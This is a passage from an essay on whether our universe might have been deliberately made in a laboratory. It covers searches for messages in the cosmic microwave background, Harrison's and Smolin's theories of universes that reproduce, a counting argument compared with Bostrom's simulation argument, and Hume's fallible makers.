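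Scott and Zibin, in *The Real Message in the Sky* (2005), reply that the maker could not set each C_l separately. The physics of the early universe blurs the pattern, so neighbouring values rise and fall together over a range of about ten. The signal also fades above l = 2,000. They estimate that all observers share only about 300 bits, after allowing for the blurring and stopping at l = 1,000. A maker who set the patches directly could send more, but only to one place at one time, because each observer sees a different part of the early universe and the view slowly changes.

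Hsu and Zee answered that the lower figure relies on an arbitrary assumption about how sharply the strengths can vary, and that 300 bits would still be enough for the simplest matrices and the symmetry of the forces. Scott and Zibin doubted that any message could reach all observers. That seems too strong, because they do not discuss constants, which are the same for everyone who shares a vacuum state.

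Hippke (2020), in *Searching for a message in the angular power spectrum of the cosmic microwave background*, looked for a message in data from the Planck and WMAP satellites. He subtracted the best-fitting standard model of cosmology from the measurements and wrote 1 where the remainder was positive and 0 where negative. He considered Hsu and Zee's three symbols, but he saw no sign of separate levels in the remainders.

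Hippke put the capacity at about 1,000 bits. All three estimates use natural logarithms, although the papers call the results bits. One natural unit is about 1.44 bits, so the figures need converting:

| Estimate | Stated capacity | Result of the formula, in natural units | Converted to bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Zee | at most 100,000 | about 46,000 | about 66,000 |
| Scott and Zibin | about 300 | about 295 | about 430 |
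| Hippke | about 1,000 | 660 | about 950 |

The correction is small compared with the disagreement over blurring, and it happens to bring Hippke's calculation closer to his rounded figure.

He found no message. The first 500 digits split 254 to 246, as fair coin tosses might, and the string passed a standard set of randomness tests. It did not match π, e, the golden ratio or the square root of 2, even after he swapped the zeros and ones. Searches in an online encyclopedia of number sequences also produced nothing convincing.

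These tests could find only a fairly crude message. Hippke notes that the digits of π would pass the randomness tests, and so would a well-compressed text. His string also contains many errors. The two satellites agree on 409 of the first 500 digits, which he thinks are about 90 per cent reliable, and he thinks the rest are about 60 per cent reliable. Those estimates imply roughly 77 wrong digits. Much of the rest of what he measured may also come from the chance pattern of our own sky, in which case a distant observer would extract a different string.

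*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) still lists messages in constants or the CMB as speculative possibilities, but it overstates Hippke's findings by describing his paper as a rebuttal of the CMB proposal. Hippke ruled out an obvious message, but Scott and Zibin's objections did more to weaken the proposal.

### Would anyone recognise a message?

Hippke could compare the CMB with a model of how it should look without a message. Nobody can make a similar comparison for the physical constants, because current theories do not predict their values. Their untidy values are consistent with a message, a random choice of vacuum state or an undiscovered law. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), 26 per cent of respondents called the constants brute facts, 20 per cent favoured selection within a multiverse, 16 per cent an underlying principle and 9 per cent an intelligent designer.

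Linde's requirement that the message not be too simple makes it harder to recognise. A message that packs a lot into a few digits looks almost random, and a striking pattern would make physicists suspect a law. If self-reproduction occurs, it would produce every available vacuum state, including the one the maker wanted, so chance would also be a strong alternative explanation.

Trying codes until one works would not prove that someone left a message, because a code can work by chance. Ten digits have ten billion possible values, so a reader who tries ten billion unrelated codes should expect about one of them to produce any particular ten-digit message. A good decoding would have to predict digits that nobody had yet measured. Even then, physicists could reasonably suspect a law, which would also predict those digits. A message would be more convincing if it contained something unrelated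 to physics, such as a picture. Hsu and Zee's message contains nothing like that, and an unknown law linking the inflation potential to the symmetry of the forces might produce the same pattern.

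## Does the idea make it likely that our universe was made?

Linde asked whether somebody made our universe, but he gave no reason to think so. Edward Harrison, a British cosmologist at the University of Massachusetts, offered one in a 1995 paper. He argued that intelligent life makes universes fit for life, and that such universes would multiply, so an inhabited universe would probably have been made. ProSocial World (2016) calls his paper the first peer-reviewed case for the idea.

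### Universes that reproduce

Harrison wanted to explain fine-tuning, the apparent fact that a universe with slightly different laws of physics would have no life. Chown writes in *Radical science* that stars would never get hot enough to start nuclear reactions if gravity were a few per cent weaker, and would burn out before intelligence could evolve if it were a few per cent stronger. The philosopher of science Rüdiger Vaas (2009), in *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything*, is more cautious about fine-tuning, because changes to several constants at once might compensate for each other.

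Harrison borrows from Darwin in his explanation, in which intelligent beings make new universes and the ones that suit life produce beings who make more, while lifeless universes leave no descendants. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Phenomena, Comment & Notes*, Harrison thought the constants might change slightly each time a universe was made, either at random, as in evolution, or on purpose, as in genetic engineering. Chown calculates that if one civilisation in each of 10 billion galaxies makes a single universe, ours will have 10 billion daughter universes and, at the same rate, 10²⁰ granddaughters.

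Harrison added intelligent makers to the physicist Lee Smolin's 1992 proposal that universes reproduce through black holes. In Smolin's proposal, as Vaas (1998) explains in *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?*, the matter collapsing inside a black hole bounces and becomes a new universe with slightly different constants. Universes with more black holes have more offspring, so after many generations a typical universe makes about as many black holes as it can. Life is a by-product of the stars that collapse into black holes.

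Smolin's version predicts that most small changes to our constants would reduce the number of black holes. Vaas reports eight known changes that would do so and none that would clearly do the opposite. But the theory implies only that most universes are nearly optimal for making black holes, so if ours turned out not to be, a defender could say that it is untypical. The theory also links reproduction to life only indirectly, since a universe full of short-lived giant stars might make many black holes and no living things. Harrison's version links them directly, but it is harder to test, because a universe made by intelligent beings need not maximise anything that astronomers can count.

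Other writers have proposed versions of the idea. The mathematician Louis Crane conjectured that future civilisations would want to make black holes, which would start new universes according to Smolin's theory. James Gardner, an amateur cosmologist, developed a "selfish biocosm" hypothesis. His paper *The Physical Constants as Biosignature* (2005) treats the constants of nature as a possible sign of life. The science writer John Gribbin also defended the idea of a designed universe. In 2021 the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb called creation in a laboratory a "less explored possibility" for our origin (quoted in HillFaith's *EXPLAIN THIS*).

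*The Beginning and the End* (2013) classes Smolin's theory as a scientific speculation and the version with makers as a philosophical one. It adds a fictional speculation, in which rival civilisations compete to make baby universes, as in sexual selection. In *Black holes in cosmological natural selection* (2014), Smolin called one version with intelligent makers elegant, but preferred to wait until physicists had tested his own theory's few predictions.

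### Would makers explain fine-tuning?

Harrison's makers must have evolved in a universe that also suited life. If other beings made that universe, we still have to explain why theirs suited life. Harrison offered two possible beginnings. God might have made the first universe and left intelligent beings to make the rest, or there might have been a large collection of universes with random laws, at least one of which happened to suit life.

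The random collection makes Harrison's theory largely unnecessary. If enough universes with different laws exist, some will suit life, and living beings can only exist in those. That would explain why we observe constants that suit life, even if nobody ever made a universe. Harrison objected that most universes in such a collection would be lifeless, which he called "waste on a truly cosmic scale". But waste is not evidence against a theory, and the first generation of universes in his own theory would be just as wasteful.

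Harrison also assumes that new universes resemble their parents. Animals pass on their traits through DNA, but nobody knows of a mechanism that would do the same for physical constants. Life-friendly universes will have life-friendly offspring if the constants are copied automatically, and may have them if makers can choose the constants. But in the universes that are easiest to make, self-reproduction would produce many different sets of constants, whatever laws the maker lived under.

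Vaas suggests that makers might want to keep the constants the same if their own universe were dying and they hoped to move to a new one, since they would need laws under which they could survive. Wanting to copy the constants would not make them able to do so.

Clément Vidal, a philosopher in Brussels, named his extension of Smolin's theory "cosmological artificial selection". Vidal (2009) published it in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* with a critical commentary by Vaas. Vaas objects that it explains our universe by something even more complex, a civilisation that can make universes. Explanations usually go from the simple to the complex. Vaas also objects that the theory relies on the makers' intentions, which it cannot specify.

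Vaas does not consider these objections fatal. Unlike God, the makers would be part of nature, so physicists could in principle study how they made our universe. He adds that if we learned to make universes ourselves, the case that ours was made would become strong, because it would be quite unlikely that ours was the first in which anyone had done so. This argument depends only on how many universes are made and how many are natural, not on fine-tuning.

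### Counting universes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used similar reasoning in his 2003 simulation argument. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025), at least one of three things is true: humans will very probably die out before they become technologically mature, mature civilisations almost never run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

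The mathematics is simple. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach maturity, and N the average number of ancestral histories that each mature civilisation simulates. For every real history there are then fN simulated ones. If all these histories contain the same number of people, the fraction of people who are simulated is

f_sim = fN / (fN + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand reaches maturity and each of those runs a million simulations, there are on average 1,000 simulations per civilisation, and 99.9 per cent of people like us are simulated. The fraction can be small only if very few civilisations reach maturity or those that do run very few simulations, which are Bostrom's other two possibilities. He assigns a "substantial probability" to our being simulated, but prefers not to give a number.

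The same counting applies to universes made in laboratories. Let k be the average number of new inhabited universes that the beings in each inhabited universe make. One natural universe then leads to k made universes in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total, including the natural universe, is 1/(1 − k), and the share of made universes is k. If k is 1 or more, the made universes keep accumulating and their share approaches 100 per cent.

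| k | Made share after three generations | Made share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | approaches 100% |
| 10 | 99.9% (1,110 of 1,111) | approaches 100% |

Because k is an average, a few prolific makers could make it large. If only one inhabited universe in a million contained makers, and the makers in each such universe made ten million inhabited universes, k would be 10. Chown's example of one new universe per galaxy gives a k of 10 billion if all the new universes are inhabited. But if makers have to use a field that interacts as weakly as the one that seems to have driven our own inflation, Linde's odds make k practically zero. The formula turns an estimate of k into a probability, but there is no good estimate of k.

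These figures only illustrate the reasoning. They assume that every inhabited universe has the same number of observers and that we cannot tell from observation which kind of universe we live in. We might be in the first generation. Bostrom answers a similar objection to his own argument by pointing out that if everybody guessed they were in a very early generation, almost everybody would be wrong.

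Bostrom has considered this extension himself and calls it the "cosmoformation argument". He thinks we would learn less from it than from the simulation argument, because it would not be very surprising if no civilisation, however advanced, could make a universe. Given the obstacles in the physics, someone who rejects the idea that our universe was made can reasonably say that making one is impossible, whereas someone who rejects the idea that we are simulated must accept that nearly all civilisations die out early or that nearly all of them choose not to run simulations.

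### Infinitely many universes

The counting also works only if the number of universes is finite, but self-reproduction would produce infinitely many natural ones. If some fraction of those contain makers, there will be infinitely many made universes too, and the share that are made will depend on the order in which they are counted. Alternating natural and made universes gives a share of one half, while listing two natural universes for each made one gives a third, although both lists eventually include every universe.

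Bostrom faces the same problem if the world contains infinitely many people. He suggests choosing a point in space and time, drawing a sphere around it, and calculating what share of the people inside are simulated. He then takes the value this share approaches as the sphere grows without limit. He counts simulated people as being where the computer running them is.

This is harder to do with baby universes. A baby universe has its own space, so a sphere in the parent universe will never contain its inhabitants, however large the sphere grows. One could instead count them all as being at the laboratory. But the universes that seem easiest to make would reproduce themselves, so infinitely many inhabitants might be counted at a single laboratory, and the share would again be undefined. Without an agreed way to compare these infinities, we could not work out how likely it is that our universe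 was made, even if we knew k exactly.

### A laboratory or a computer?

Linde's suggestion is easy to confuse with the idea that we live in a simulation, since both involve intelligent beings who start a world and live outside it. They differ most in the resources they require, because a maker in a laboratory only has to supply the seed, whereas a simulator has to compute every step for as long as the simulated world lasts.

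In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued on astrophysical grounds that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that such critiques assume a complete simulation, whereas simulators would need to compute only enough to convince the people inside. Video games, for example, draw only what a player can see. Even if a complete simulation were possible, the same computer could run a far larger number of simplified ones, so we would be much more likely to be in a simplified one.

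The difference in resources also affects how many generations can be counted. If simulated people start running simulations of their own, the original computer has to do that work too. Bostrom therefore expects simulators to prevent this or to end simulations that use too much computing power, so most simulated civilisations would never run any themselves. A made universe uses none of its maker's resources after it separates, and neither do its descendants, so the laboratory calculation can include many generations, while Bostrom's formula needs only one.

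Simulators would have far more control over their universe after creating it than Linde's maker would. They could watch us, change the laws of nature and edit the memory of anyone who noticed. They could also tell us that we live in a simulation, for instance by making a message window pop up in front of us. Linde's maker could at most have left a message at the beginning, and nobody has found one. But the lack of a message is only weak evidence against either idea, because simulators might prefer to hide and a laboratory maker might have had no way to write one.

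A simulation could also be switched off. The philosopher Preston Greene has warned that simulators might do this if we found evidence that we were simulated, because a simulation meant to show how real civilisations develop would then lose its value. Linde's maker could not end our universe, and our universe would survive the death of the one it came from. Vaas points out that a simulation, by contrast, cannot outlast the world that contains its computer.

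Finally, the simulation argument works only if a computer can produce a conscious mind. Someone who denies this can dismiss the idea that we are simulated, but cannot dismiss Linde's suggestion for the same reason, because the inhabitants of a universe made in a laboratory would have brains of ordinary matter. However, Linde's suggestion requires a greater technological advance than Bostrom's, since computers already exist and are improving, while nobody has made a universe of any size.

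### Would anyone want to?

A civilisation that could make universes but never did would add nothing to k. According to Smithsonian magazine, Harrison gave three possible motives for making one: it is the only way to prove that you know how, the new universe might suit intelligent life better than your own, and you might be able to move into it. Vaas adds curiosity and entertainment as motives, and imagines that our universe might have been an accident in somebody's particle collider.

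Most of these motives are weaker if the maker loses all contact with the new universe. The maker could not watch it for entertainment, and a curious physicist would learn little from it. Simulators, by contrast, can look at their results and run the program again. The same separation that weakens these motives allows a laboratory universe to be made with so few resources. Altruism could still be a motive, since a maker who thinks that life is good does not need to see it.

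A civilisation might also make universes without meaning to. Crane later said that he was more interested in making black holes as a source of energy than as a way to make universes. If Smolin is right that black holes produce universes, a civilisation that built them for power would also produce enormous numbers of universes. These would count towards k, but they would not be designer universes, because nobody would have chosen their laws or put a message in them.

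Ethical doubts could reduce k. A new universe might contain a vast amount of suffering, and its maker could do nothing to help. A civilisation might ban the experiment for this reason, while one that valued existence for its own sake might make as many universes as it could. Everett (2010), in *An Argument for Humean Creationism*, considers the same choice for simulated worlds and doubts that any ban would hold, because one dissident with a powerful computer could make countless worlds in his basement. A ban on making universes might be easier to enforce, because a laboratory that comes close to the Planck temperature would presumably be hard to hide, but a single universe made despite the ban could still give rise to many others.

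### Fallible makers

The idea of a limited and possibly incompetent maker is much older than the theory of inflation. In *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the Scottish philosopher David Hume examined the argument that an orderly world must be the work of a perfect God. He compared the world to a fine ship whose builder may turn out to be a "stupid mechanic" copying a craft that others had improved over centuries. Similarly, many worlds "might have been botched and bungled" before somebody managed to make ours. Hume added that several makers might have shared the work, as people do when they build a house.

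Hume argued that the order of the world reveals little about its cause. Even if it proved that there was a maker, it would not prove that the maker was wise, good or alone. The same applies to Linde's hacker. Harrison borrowed Hume's phrase when he suggested that the first universes might have been the "botched and bungled creations" of a sorcerer's apprentice.

Ted Everett, a philosopher who spoke on the subject at Geneseo in New York State in 2010, thinks that Hume's makers probably exist. He begins with an attendant looking after 99 brains in vats, each of which has exactly the same experiences as the attendant. Since the attendant can't tell whether he is one of the brains, he should put the probability that he is at 99 per cent or more. Everett then supposes that the brains receive the attendant's experiences ten minutes late. He argues that this makes no difference, because the attendant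 still can't tell whether he is living through the original moment or a later copy.

Everett expects our descendants to run millions or billions of simulated worlds, some of which will contain people who believe that they are living in 2010. If there are ever m worlds of that kind, including the real one, the probability that ours is artificial is (m − 1)/m, which is nearly 1 for a billion worlds. Bostrom draws the weaker conclusion that one of three things is true, because he leaves open whether anyone will ever run the simulations. Everett predicts that our descendants will, so his conclusion that we are probably artificial is only as reliable as that prediction.

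Everett's argument also gives no direct support to Linde, because it concerns computer simulations. Both men imagine the maker as an imperfect being who lives in a natural world of his own. But Everett's makers could watch us and strike us with lightning, and he says the worst we could do to them is disappoint them. Linde's hacker would never find out whether we had disappointed him.
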